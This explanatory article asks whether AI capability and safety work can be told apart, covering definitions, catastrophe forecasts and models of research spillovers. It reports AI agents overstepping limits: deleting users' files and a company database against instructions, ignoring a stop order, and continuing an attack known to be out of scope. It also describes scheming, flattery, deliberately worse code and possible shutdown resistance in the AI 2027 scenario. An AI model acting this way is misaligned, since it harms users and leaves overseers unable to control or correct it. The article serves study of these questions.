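# Separating AI capability from AI safety work when controllability is part of the product

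## What forecasters separate, and why it is disputed

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually divide technical work on it into capability work, which extends what AI systems can do, and safety work, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Forecasters of AI catastrophe often ask separately how fast capability and the means of keeping it safe are growing, and they worry more as capability pulls ahead.

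Critics reply that the companies building AI capability also produce much of the safety, and for the same reasons. Customers pay for systems that do what they're told, so a company that wants their money has to make its systems somewhat controllable, whether or not anyone there cares about catastrophe. If that is right, a forecaster who counts only work labelled "safety" will underestimate how much protection the world will get, and may also overestimate how much an extra safety researcher adds.

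The dispute uses three words that people define in several ways. As working senses:

- Capability is what a system can achieve when it is trying to achieve it.
- Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developer or user intends.
- Controllability is how reliably people can direct, limit, correct and stop a system.

### How a language model is built

Most of the argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes six stages in making such a system, from collecting data to monitoring the product after release. The dispute is about the middle stages.

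Pre-training is the long and expensive part. Developers run enormous amounts of text, and often images and audio, through a neural network, a set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. At this stage, a language model's task is usually to predict the next fragment of text, and training adjusts the connections slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" contains a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to use it helpfully. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the internet.

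Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. A newer variant replaces the human judge with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs properly.

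Post-training improves both a model's capability and its behaviour, so forecasters cannot separate the two by training stage. RLHF teaches a model to behave as people want, training with mechanical checks makes it better at mathematics and programming, and developers use both methods in the same stage. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A company's spending on post-training is therefore a poor measure of its spending on safety.

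The last stage is deployment, when a developer combines the model with other software and releases it to users as a chatbot or an agent. An agent can use tools to create files, run commands and take actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. The added software, too, can serve both safety and capability. It may include a filter that blocks harmful requests, as well as "scaffolding", extra programs that let the model plan and pursue a goal over many steps. Misunderstandings can do more harm with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent may have already acted on a misread request, while a user can ignore a chatbot's bad paragraph.

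### What a forecast of catastrophe contains

Risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A usable forecast of AI catastrophe therefore has to specify the event, its probability, the date by which it would occur, and the conditions under which that probability holds. Capability and safety are part of those conditions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record at prediction), conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one set of probabilities for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and another for rapid progress, in which AI can match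 or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert answered as follows.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Changing any part of the question changes the probability a lot. The median expert gave a 62% probability to a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Saying that somebody "puts AI risk at 10%" therefore means very little without the exact question.

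The conditions in this survey describe only capability. The experts were not told how much safety work to assume in the rapid world, and their written reasons show that they made different assumptions. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules into force before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others were less sure. The median expert also gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The 10% in the bottom row of the table is thus a forecast for a world that takes some protective action against AI risks, and each respondent made their own assumption about how much.

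This is one reason to track safety separately. The other, more practical reason is that people who want to lower the risk need to know where extra time or money would do so. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, shows how closely forecasting and planning go together in this field. The interviewer asked when the first human-level AI would arrive and how likely an existential catastrophe was, which most respondents took to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The interviewer then asked which research direction would reduce the risk most, and whether it might backfire. Respondents were most excited about research into the inner workings of models, testing of their behaviour from outside, and the study of governance.

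Answering that kind of question requires dividing the work somehow. If a donor worried about catastrophe pays for faster chips, she adds a little to an enormous industry that would have made them without her, and she may bring the danger nearer. If she pays for research on a problem that somebody must solve before AI is safe, and that no company has a reason to solve, her money might matter a good deal. This research could still backfire, because work intended to make a system safer can also make it easier to sell. But critics dispute the plan's assumption that she can tell the neglected problems from the ones industry will solve anyway.

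### An assistant that deletes the wrong files

The critics' point is easiest to see in a small accident. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a software developer asked an AI coding agent to repair a collection of programs for analysing stock-options data. His instructions were sensible. The agent was to copy the relevant files, work on the copies, test the repairs and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. In the last, the agent had to clear out an old testing area that contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to a different place on the disk. These pointed to the live files. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 files that it should not have touched, in less than two minutes, along with the stored history that might have restored them. (The account rests on a single Reddit post, since deleted, so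 the details are one person's word.)

The incident was both a safety failure and a product defect. The agent did damage that its user had expressly tried to prevent, and no one wants to buy an agent that does this. An engineer who fixes the fault makes the system both safer and easier to sell, so it would be pointless to divide her hours between safety work and product work.

*Change my mind*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, judges an AI system by its "effectiveness", which is roughly what a person can get done with it and how quickly. When the AI does all the hard work, effectiveness has two components, intelligence (the system's ability to achieve goals) and controllability. If the user could convey her goals perfectly, only intelligence would limit the result. Since she can't, a very intelligent system may still be of little use to her. On this account, customers want effectiveness,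 so controllability is part of what they pay for.

Such accidents can be hard to classify, though. As far as the report shows, the agent was trying to do what it had been asked, but it failed to recognise a junction. In the working senses above, that is a lack of capability, even though the result was a loss of control over the user's own files.

By contrast, Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes a case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, among the most capable models for programming at the time, met a problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by wiping the company's database without anyone's approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, adds that the agent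 had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. This looks more like a failure of alignment, since the agent acted against its instructions. But one can't be certain from press reports, because if the model had simply lost track of the instruction, capability would be to blame again.

TechRadar describes another incident, in which Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent access to her email after it had done well on a small practice inbox. On the real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued when she told it to stop.

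All three users lost control of their agents and had reason to think worse of the product, but the causes may have been quite different. To predict whether such accidents will become rarer as models improve, a forecaster needs to know what caused each one. Greater capability should fix an agent's ignorance of Windows folders, but it might do nothing to stop an agent from overriding a prohibition.

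### Three questions

The dispute is really several disputes, and people on both sides tend to run them together.

One dispute is whether capability and safety can be distinguished at all. If alignment means doing what the programmer intends, then a chess program intended to win becomes more aligned whenever it gets better at chess. Defenders of the distinction can answer that this confuses a system's goal with how well it achieves that goal. They can also point to clear cases, such as faster chips, which hardly anyone would call safety research. But faster chips permit larger models, which often follow instructions better. So the distinction may be conceptually sound but still fail to sort much of the work that laboratories do.

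Another disputed question is how much safety companies supply for their own reasons. Accidental deletion is about the best example for the critics, because the loss falls on the paying customer, who notices it at once, knows which product caused it and can complain in public. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, complained publicly in the case Tom's Hardware covered in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, although he recovered his files from Dropbox. Even so, the pressure on the seller is weaker than one might expect. Most of the Reddit users who discussed the stock-options accident blamed the developer for keeping no proper backup.

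Commercial incentives do less to explain work on other dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. A model that gives such help is doing what its user asked, and the harm falls on other people, so the customer has no complaint. Customers' desire for obedient software therefore can't be the only reason the companies added the safeguards. A company's ordinary care may also not be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Adam Gleave, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, regarded it as an open question whether a reasonably careful company could prevent an AI takeover.

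The remaining question is what to compare the risk with. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked its respondents to imagine a world in which catastrophe would happen "absent any effort from the AI safety community", and to say what that community did to prevent it. This is a natural way to ask what the community is for, but a world without the community would still have some safety work, because companies would go on training their models to follow instructions.

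The estimated value of safety work depends on the baseline it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if nobody does any safety work, 4% if companies do only the work that serves their own interest, and 3% if independent researchers and donors add their efforts. All the work together lowers the risk by seven percentage points compared with no safety work, while the independent work lowers it by one point compared with the companies' work alone. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every probability but appear to disagree widely about the value of safety work, because one reports seven points and the other reports one.

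## Definitions of capability, alignment and controllability

A chess program that wins more games has become more aligned under some definitions of alignment and only more capable under others. People who disagree about whether capability and safety are separable may therefore just be using different definitions.

### Capability as success at many goals

The best-known definition of machine intelligence comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They examined more than 70 earlier definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they explain that goals matter because nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent without an objective, and that range matters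 because success in one fixed, familiar setting doesn't show that an agent can cope with the unexpected.

The formal version is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a five-bit description has a weight of 1/32 and one with a ten-bit description 1/1,024. No general procedure can calculate K, so the formula is an ideal rather than a practical test. But *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the same sum still works as a measure over a smaller set of environments.

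The formula does not refer to the agent's makers or users. Each environment's rewards define the goal there, and an agent with a high score would presumably be good at destructive goals as well as useful ones. Capability is therefore separable from alignment under this definition.

However, the formula scores only what the agent actually does. A program that could win at chess but refuses to play gets the same chess score as one that can't play at all. An agent that pursues only one goal of its own would also score badly in most environments, however dangerous it was. The working definition of capability is therefore what a system can achieve *when it is trying to*.

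### Effectiveness as capability that someone can use

The Effective Altruism Forum essay described earlier defines "effectiveness", its name for what customers want, by comparing two systems, X and Y. X is at least as effective as Y if a person with X can do everything she could have done with Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if she can also do at least one thing faster.

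Oddly, a system can therefore become less effective without changing. In 2012, the image-recognition program AlexNet let its owner classify far more pictures than she could have sorted by hand. Today free tools do the job better, so AlexNet gives her no advantage. The essay suggests fixing a date for the comparison, for example by describing a system's effectiveness relative to the tools of 2022.

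The essay's division of effectiveness into intelligence and controllability becomes unclear if the person does some important steps herself. One could ask how well she and the system together carry out a third person's wishes. But the Legg–Hutter definition needs a goal, and it's hard to say what goal the pair has unless the system already shares her goals perfectly.

Even where the division works, it doesn't help a forecaster who can observe only how useful AI has become. Better chips and better obedience would both raise effectiveness, so the forecaster couldn't tell which had improved. Low effectiveness doesn't guarantee safety either, because a powerful system that always pursued the same destructive goal would be useless to every customer but still very dangerous.

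### Alignment as a result and alignment as an aim

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies at least three ideals behind the word "alignment". Under one of them, "Task Reliability", a system is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. By this definition, a chess program that loses is misaligned. Capability and alignment become the same quantity for any given task, so nobody could separate them.

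In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares it to a human assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them, when in fact he prefers oranges. She is aligned because she is trying to get him what he wants. Teaching her about his tastes would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Likewise, losing a game doesn't make a chess program misaligned if it was trying to win.

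Christiano's definition separates alignment from capability, but he concedes that it is extremely imprecise and that it's unclear what "trying" means for a machine. A system's training objective doesn't necessarily reveal its aim. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, for instance, but few people make that their aim in life. The separation between alignment and capability breaks down at very low levels of capability, because if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with its employer, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with him.

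OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) offers a way to test for a model's aims without first settling what they are. A model is "intent misaligned" if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of producing A and of distinguishing situations that call for A from those that call for B. The paper applies this idea to Codex, an early programming model. When given code with subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of writing. This gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Defining alignment by results would miss the gap, because the results show only the quality of the code.

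Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction, but its definition of misalignment requires harm. A system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. "Knowingly" means that the reason for the harmful output lies inside the system, even if the system can't state it. If a system jokes about death to someone at a funeral because it hasn't been told about the funeral, that is a mistake rather than misalignment.

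If alignment is defined by results, the verdict on a system can also change over time. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system was aligned, judged by what its users wanted and knew then. If Transformers later did severe harm, anyone judging only by consequences would have to call it misaligned in retrospect. Großmann concludes that evaluators should fix the intention in advance and assess the system against it. This is good advice for forecasters too, since they could otherwise count any future disaster as an alignment failure.

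### Could an uncaring agent be profitable?

These two readings of alignment conflicted in an online exchange between a sceptic and a defender of the distinction. The sceptic used the chess example to argue that the distinction is fuzzy, and added that many techniques proposed for alignment had also improved performance. He asked whether alignment is really the neglected part of the field if companies want aligned systems because they are more useful.

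The defender answered by defining alignment in terms of what an AI tries to do. He granted that if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable, then alignment research is part of capabilities research. But he thought it was a very small part, since faster chips and better programming tools make systems more capable without affecting what they try to do.

His main example was a future AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does. The programmers would have to choose its basic drives, the machine counterparts of hunger, pain or sympathy. He said that nobody knows which drives would produce an honest, cooperative and kind agent, and that a company could build a competent one without knowing. Some human sociopaths are highly competent but have little compassion. AI agents like this could plan, invent and do science at a profit as long as their owners could stop them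 from breaking free.

The sceptic wasn't persuaded. He said GPT-4 followed users' intentions more often than GPT-3 mainly because OpenAI had used more computing power, so more computing power does seem to improve alignment. He also thought the leading companies were working hard to make their models honest and cooperative.

The two were using different definitions when they discussed chips. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 counts as alignment if alignment means giving users what they want. If alignment means trying to give users what they want, the improvement counts only to the extent that the newer model's aims changed, and better answers alone don't show that they did.

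But agreeing on terms would resolve only part of the disagreement. The sociopath example shows that competence and good motives are conceptually distinct, and that a buyer might pay for the first without getting the second, but it doesn't show that companies will neglect motives. The defender also said he was describing a different kind of AI from today's language models. He worried more generally that the training that makes current models docile may stop working on systems capable enough to be dangerous, and no definition of alignment can settle whether that prediction is right.

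Christiano's definition also doesn't specify why an agent tries to do what its user wants. The agent may share her values or get something in return, and it is aligned in either case, so even a sociopathic agent could pass as aligned for years. But an agent that serves its user only as part of a bargain may stop when the bargain no longer suits it.

### Controllability without shared aims

Controllability concerns what people can do to a system, regardless of the system's aims. A car has no aims, but its driver can steer and stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that work on losing control of AI often fails to define control or specify what people would lose.

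Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, define a deployed system as controllable if it reliably yields when someone with authority interrupts, overrides, redirects or restricts it, and otherwise works normally. The last condition excludes systems that never do anything. They also require control to persist, so an agent that obeys a restriction at one step must keep obeying it in later steps. ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification, covers whether operators can observe a system's state, how the system moves between states, and what resources are needed to transfer control.

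A related term, corrigibility, describes the agent's own attitude. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports the definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible agent cooperates when people correct it, shut it down or change its goals, despite incentives to resist. Controllability doesn't require cooperation, because people can also control an agent from outside, for example by withholding passwords or requiring approval before each action.

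A system may be controllable without being aligned. Whether it can be aligned without being controllable is more controversial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) holds that alignment with the developer is enough for control, because a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. Li and colleagues deny that a deployed agent's aligned behaviour guarantees that anyone can stop it.

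An agent with imperfect knowledge can be aligned without being controllable. Suppose a manager orders an agent to stop moving a company's records. The agent believes that a half-finished transfer would corrupt the files and that the manager doesn't realise this, so it carries on. But the manager has just discovered that the records are going to a thief. The agent was trying to do what she wanted, so it was aligned in Christiano's sense, but it was not controllable. An agent with perfect aims and perfect knowledge would have stopped. Since no real system has perfect knowledge, a forecaster shouldn't infer controllability from good intentions.

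Some researchers fear that controllability must fall as capability rises. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats this as an open empirical question and proposes that a system could be far more capable than humans yet remain highly steerable. It also distinguishes steering by authorized people from steering by anyone else. A model that its developer can easily steer may be just as easy for a thief to steer, which is a particular problem for models that anyone can download and modify.

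### Five cases

The definitions are easiest to compare by asking whether a given change to a system increases the property each one defines. In the table, "intelligence" means the Legg–Hutter score, and "alignment" means alignment with the user unless otherwise noted.

| Change to the system | Intelligence | Effectiveness | Alignment by result | Alignment by aim | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
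| Run it on a faster chip | Up | Up | Up | No change | No change, or down if people can't keep up |
| Correct its factual errors | Up | Up | Up | Up only if it knew better | Little change |
| Stop it flattering the user | Depends on the goal | Up if flattery misled her | Depends on which of her wishes count | Up only if it knew she wanted the truth | Little change |
| Keep it within its authorised scope | Down where trespassing pays | Usually up | Up if the limit reflects her wishes | Up only if it understood the limit | Up |
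| Make it refuse a malicious user | Down | Down for him | Down for him, up for the developer | Down for him, up for the developer | Down for him, up for the developer |

A faster chip is the clearest example of capability without alignment, if we define alignment by a system's aims. But not everyone would agree that a faster chip makes a system more intelligent. Some of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected describe intelligence as the good use of limited time and resources, and a chip gives a system more resources without improving how it uses them. Legg and Hutter reject that condition as superfluous or wrong, because they think only performance matters. Speed can also reduce control. The coding agent that deleted its user's live files did so in under two minutes, and on faster hardware the user would have had even less time to intervene.

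A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because its training data never contained the right one lacks knowledge. If it can retrieve the right date but gives another, it may be misaligned under the Codex test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classifies errors differently. It separates what a model can do from its "propensities", or tendencies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code counts a tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, as a propensity. The law firm BCLP notes that the same list includes both unreliable performance and misalignment with human intent. A forecaster who took "propensity" to mean "alignment" would therefore count many errors caused by missing knowledge as alignment failures.

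Under "Takeover Avoidance", another of Jha and colleagues' ideals, a system is misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects in the world. People who hold this ideal may object to reducing hallucination without other precautions, because doing so would also make a system with a hidden harmful goal better at pursuing it.

**Flattery of the user.** A man shows a chatbot a poor business plan, and it tells him the plan is brilliant. He enjoys the praise and rates the answer highly, but he also wants his business to survive. Whether the chatbot did what he wanted depends on which wish counts. If alignment is defined by what the chatbot is trying to do, one must also know whether it recognised the plan's faults and understood that he would want to hear them. Jha and colleagues observe that a less flattering model may need better access to the facts and more willingness to contradict people,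 but some researchers worry about giving developers the power to overrule users' beliefs.

In current systems, the difference between capability and alignment is most visible when an agent acts beyond its authorised scope. In *No More, No Less* (2026), agents came across extra instructions while they worked, some useful for the task and others unrelated to the user's request. GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability but was comparatively poor at keeping to the task, while Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well at both. In an example with missing database records, all three agents compared used the helpful hint, but only Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the irrelevant instruction.

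An agent may exceed its scope because it doesn't know the limits, in which case more capability might help. For a case where the agent may have known them, Großmann cites an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that they should continue, because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. If that statement reflects how the agent reached its decision, the agent knew the limit and exceeded it. Recent definitions from OpenAI and METR count such unauthorised action as misalignment even if it does no harm, whereas Google DeepMind's definition would require some harm.

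**Obedience to a malicious user.** A system that gives a man excellent help with a fraud is capable, effective, aligned and controllable relative to him. Refusing him lowers its Legg–Hutter score in any environment that rewards the fraud, although it could still commit it. Refusing also reduces his control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes this effect of refusals generally, since a system that follows its developer's rules will turn down some users' instructions. The developer may reasonably call the refusal an improvement in alignment and control, but neither party's definition includes the victim's interests unless the developer chooses to include them. Jha and colleagues' remaining ideal, "Social Judiciousness", does include them, because it concerns a system's effects on society.

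## How forecasts model capability progress and safety progress

After defining what to count, a forecaster still has to decide how capability and safety change over time, and at what point the difference between them becomes dangerous. The simplest model compares the capability of AI systems with the highest level that people could handle safely.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) In this model, the "capability frontier" is the level of AI capability a company or state has reached, and the "safety range" is the highest level it can develop or deploy safely. Deployment is safe if and only if the safety range is above the frontier. Capability research raises the frontier, and technical safety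 research raises the range.

The model also includes risk evaluation, which is tracking and forecasting both levels, and capability restraint, which is the ability to hold back when the frontier is about to cross the safety range. Restraint matters because a company that learns its next AI model is unsafe gains little if competition forces it to release the model anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore argue that a race would devalue much existing safety research, because tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden aims are useful mainly to people who can act on the results.

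They also argue that speed itself is harmful. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to use each AI system for safety research before a better one replaces it, so they will have made less progress by the time any given level of capability arrives. This follows if safety research advances at a steady rate per year, but it is much less convincing if safety advances mainly because capability does.

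The safety range in this model covers only a takeover by misaligned AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other dangers, including deliberate misuse of aligned AGI and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. They point out that solving alignment would not by itself remove any of them. A forecast of AI catastrophe in general would need more than one safety range.

It is also hard to know where the range ends without going past it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its systems, in which it admitted that its pre-release audits had not detected any misalignment that severe.

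### The two levels in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a widely read forecast that turns this comparison into a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses each generation of AI to build the next. It expresses the speed-up as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning progress from better training methods rather than more computing power. With a multiplier of 3, a week of research with AI achieves as much as three weeks without it. Because algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 5.

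| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Often flatters its users |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| March to June 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, rising to 10 | Misaligned but not plotting; honest only where training can check |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Willing to scheme against OpenBrain |

The forecast quantifies capability at each stage but only describes alignment. That's probably the honest choice, since nobody has a comparable measure of alignment, but it means readers have to judge the claim that alignment falls behind by the reasons given for it.

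The main reason the human effort at alignment fails is that OpenBrain trains its systems mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside the areas where OpenBrain can check the answers, training can't distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest. OpenBrain then uses Agent-3 to help align Agent-4, which fails for much the same reasons. Agent-3 can't tell success from failure well enough, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety.

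One capability breakthrough also makes safety harder. OpenBrain lets its models reason in long strings of numbers instead of English, which improves their thinking but makes it unreadable to people. Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that their story would be importantly different, and more optimistic, if AI systems still reasoned in mostly faithful English when they began to automate research.

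According to a summary by the forum user StanislavKrym, the story has two endings, which depend on what people do after they catch Agent-4 trying to align its successor to itself. In the "race" ending, they clear Agent-4, and AI systems eventually take over. In the "slowdown" ending, they cut it off from its shared memory, gather more evidence and find it guilty. A later system, Safer-1, reasons in a form that people can follow.

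The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same levels of capability and alignment. In Carlsmith's terms, the frontier has already passed the safety range by then, and what happens next depends on OpenBrain's restraint. So the relative speed of capability and safety progress creates the danger in the scenario but doesn't determine the outcome.

However, a company that waits until the gap is wide may no longer be able to hold back. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* finds it plausible that a system as capable and misaligned as Agent-4 would resist a shutdown. In the same team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, restraint comes much earlier. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade spent partly on solving alignment.

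None of this gives a probability of catastrophe. *AI 2027* depicts one path among many, and its authors wrote the hopeful ending second, to show how things might go better. The year in the title was only their most likely one at publication, and their median dates were somewhat later.

### Adding spillovers

If the danger is that capability will advance faster than safety, the natural remedy is differential progress. This means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology, whether or not technology as a whole moves faster. A safety researcher can then defend work that also improves capability by arguing that it improves safety more.

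Critics object that capability work also improves safety, so a model in which each kind of research advances only its own area is wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to think capability work helps safety, although they oppose racing. Better systems are more relevant for alignment researchers to study, since findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones. Better systems can also do some of the research themselves.

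A small amount of algebra can hold both spillovers. Let x be the effort that goes into safety work each year and y the effort that goes into capability work. Then:

Growth in capability = ay + kx

Growth in the safely handled level = bx + my

Here a and b are the direct effects of each kind of work. The spillover from safety work to capability is k, and the spillover from capability work to safety is m. The table uses invented numbers, with ten units of capability effort for each unit of safety effort and both direct effects set to 1. "Gap" is how much capability outgrows the safely handled level in a year.

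| Case | Capability | Safely handled level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillovers | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Spillovers of k = 0.3 and m = 0.6 | 10.3 | 7 | 3.3 |
| The same spillovers, no safety effort | 10 | 6 | 4 |

With these numbers, the critics are right that safety comes mostly from capability work. Six of the seven units of safety are a by-product of it, and a forecaster who counted only x would have missed them. Ending all safety work would raise the growth of the gap only from 3.3 to 4.

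Safety work can still be important when there are spillovers. Suppose the safely handled level starts 12 units above the frontier. Without spillovers, the single unit of safety effort postpones the crossing from 1.2 years to 1.33, a delay of about seven weeks. With spillovers, it postpones the crossing from 3 years to about 3.6, a delay of more than seven months. Each unit of safety work closes less of the gap with spillovers because some of it leaks into capability, but it delays the crossing longer because the gap is growing more slowly.

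Spillovers also weaken the argument that a faster race must leave safety further behind. Without spillovers, doubling capability effort halves the safety gained per unit of capability, from 0.1 to 0.05, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say. With spillovers, the ratio falls only from 0.68 to 0.64. The result therefore depends almost entirely on m, which nobody has measured.

There is no good reason to treat m as constant. The switch to unreadable reasoning in *AI 2027* has a negative m because it raises capability and lowers the level of capability that people can handle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that researchers expect most current alignment techniques to work only over a limited range of capability. If that's right, m could stay reassuringly high for years and then fall sharply.

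A deeper assumption is that both quantities share a scale. Carlsmith's definition provides one in principle, because it expresses the safety range as a level of capability. But in practice researchers measure capability by scores or by the length of the tasks a system can finish, and safety by things like how often the system deceives people. Subtracting one from the other is meaningless until somebody works out what level of capability a given rate of deception makes safe to deploy. The claim that some project "advances safety more than capability" has the same problem, because comparing b with k also requires a common unit.

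### Research that needs years

One alignment researcher rejects the argument that research is justified if it advances safety more than capability. He thinks most such research does more harm than good, because it leaves less time for work that can't be hurried.

One toy model assumes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of these divide into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 divide into four pieces that each take 25 years of continuous work, however many people are added. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 of the easily divided person-years but brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years, which is one year too short for the 25-year pieces.

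This project did far more for alignment than for capability by any count of person-years. It would be worthwhile under the algebra above, because the algebra treats a unit of safety work as the same regardless of who does it or when.

He expects studies of how current systems behave to be mostly divisible, because many people can observe models in parallel. Theory is harder to divide, because a field is sometimes built around slightly bad concepts and no one finds better ones until a new generation grows up. He therefore worries less about theoretical work that might advance capability than about most experimental work, though he admits that real research is more complicated than his example.

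The example is also set up so that two years decide the outcome. Losing two years would do no damage to the long pieces if AGI is 40 years away, and there would never have been time to finish them if it's 20 years away. A two-year acceleration prevents them from being finished only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who thought every date between 10 and 50 years away equally likely would put the chance of that at 5%, and would have to weigh it against the chance that nobody would otherwise have done the 900 person-years of work. Accelerating might still be a bad trade, but that is no longer obvious.

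The main question is whether alignment research includes pieces that take many years of thought. The history of mathematics and physics gives some reason to expect them, but it doesn't show that alignment depends on an advance of that kind. Fast AI researchers might also finish such work sooner. The copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* think about 50 times as fast as people, so they could do 25 years of thought in six months. But OpenBrain would then be relying on an unaligned system for the theory it needs to align that system.

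### Can leakage cancel the benefit of funding?

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a body that arranges cooperation between AI laboratories, charges a fee for each deal and spends the proceeds on alignment research. A Pigouvian tax makes people pay for harm their activity does to others, and here the harm is that cooperation brings dangerous AI sooner. A share of the research money, ρ, leaks into capability. The fund can tolerate this leakage and still succeed if safety reaches the required level before competition would drive the leading laboratory to deploy.

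In the simpler version of the model, success is possible only if ρ stays below a critical value:

ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + L\*κ)

α is how much a unit of money speeds up safety learning, and κ is how much it speeds up capability when it leaks. Γ is how far the leading laboratory still has to go before it would deploy, on a logarithmic scale. L\* is the amount of safety progress still needed, and τ is how long safety research runs before deployment. A funder can therefore tolerate more leakage when deployment is far away and less when much of the safety work remains.

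If we assume for illustration that τΓα and L\*κ are equal, the critical value is 50%. If a fund with no leakage needs one unit of money, a fund that leaks 25% needs two units and one that leaks 40% needs five. At 50%, no amount is enough, because each extra dollar speeds up capability by as much as it helps safety catch up.

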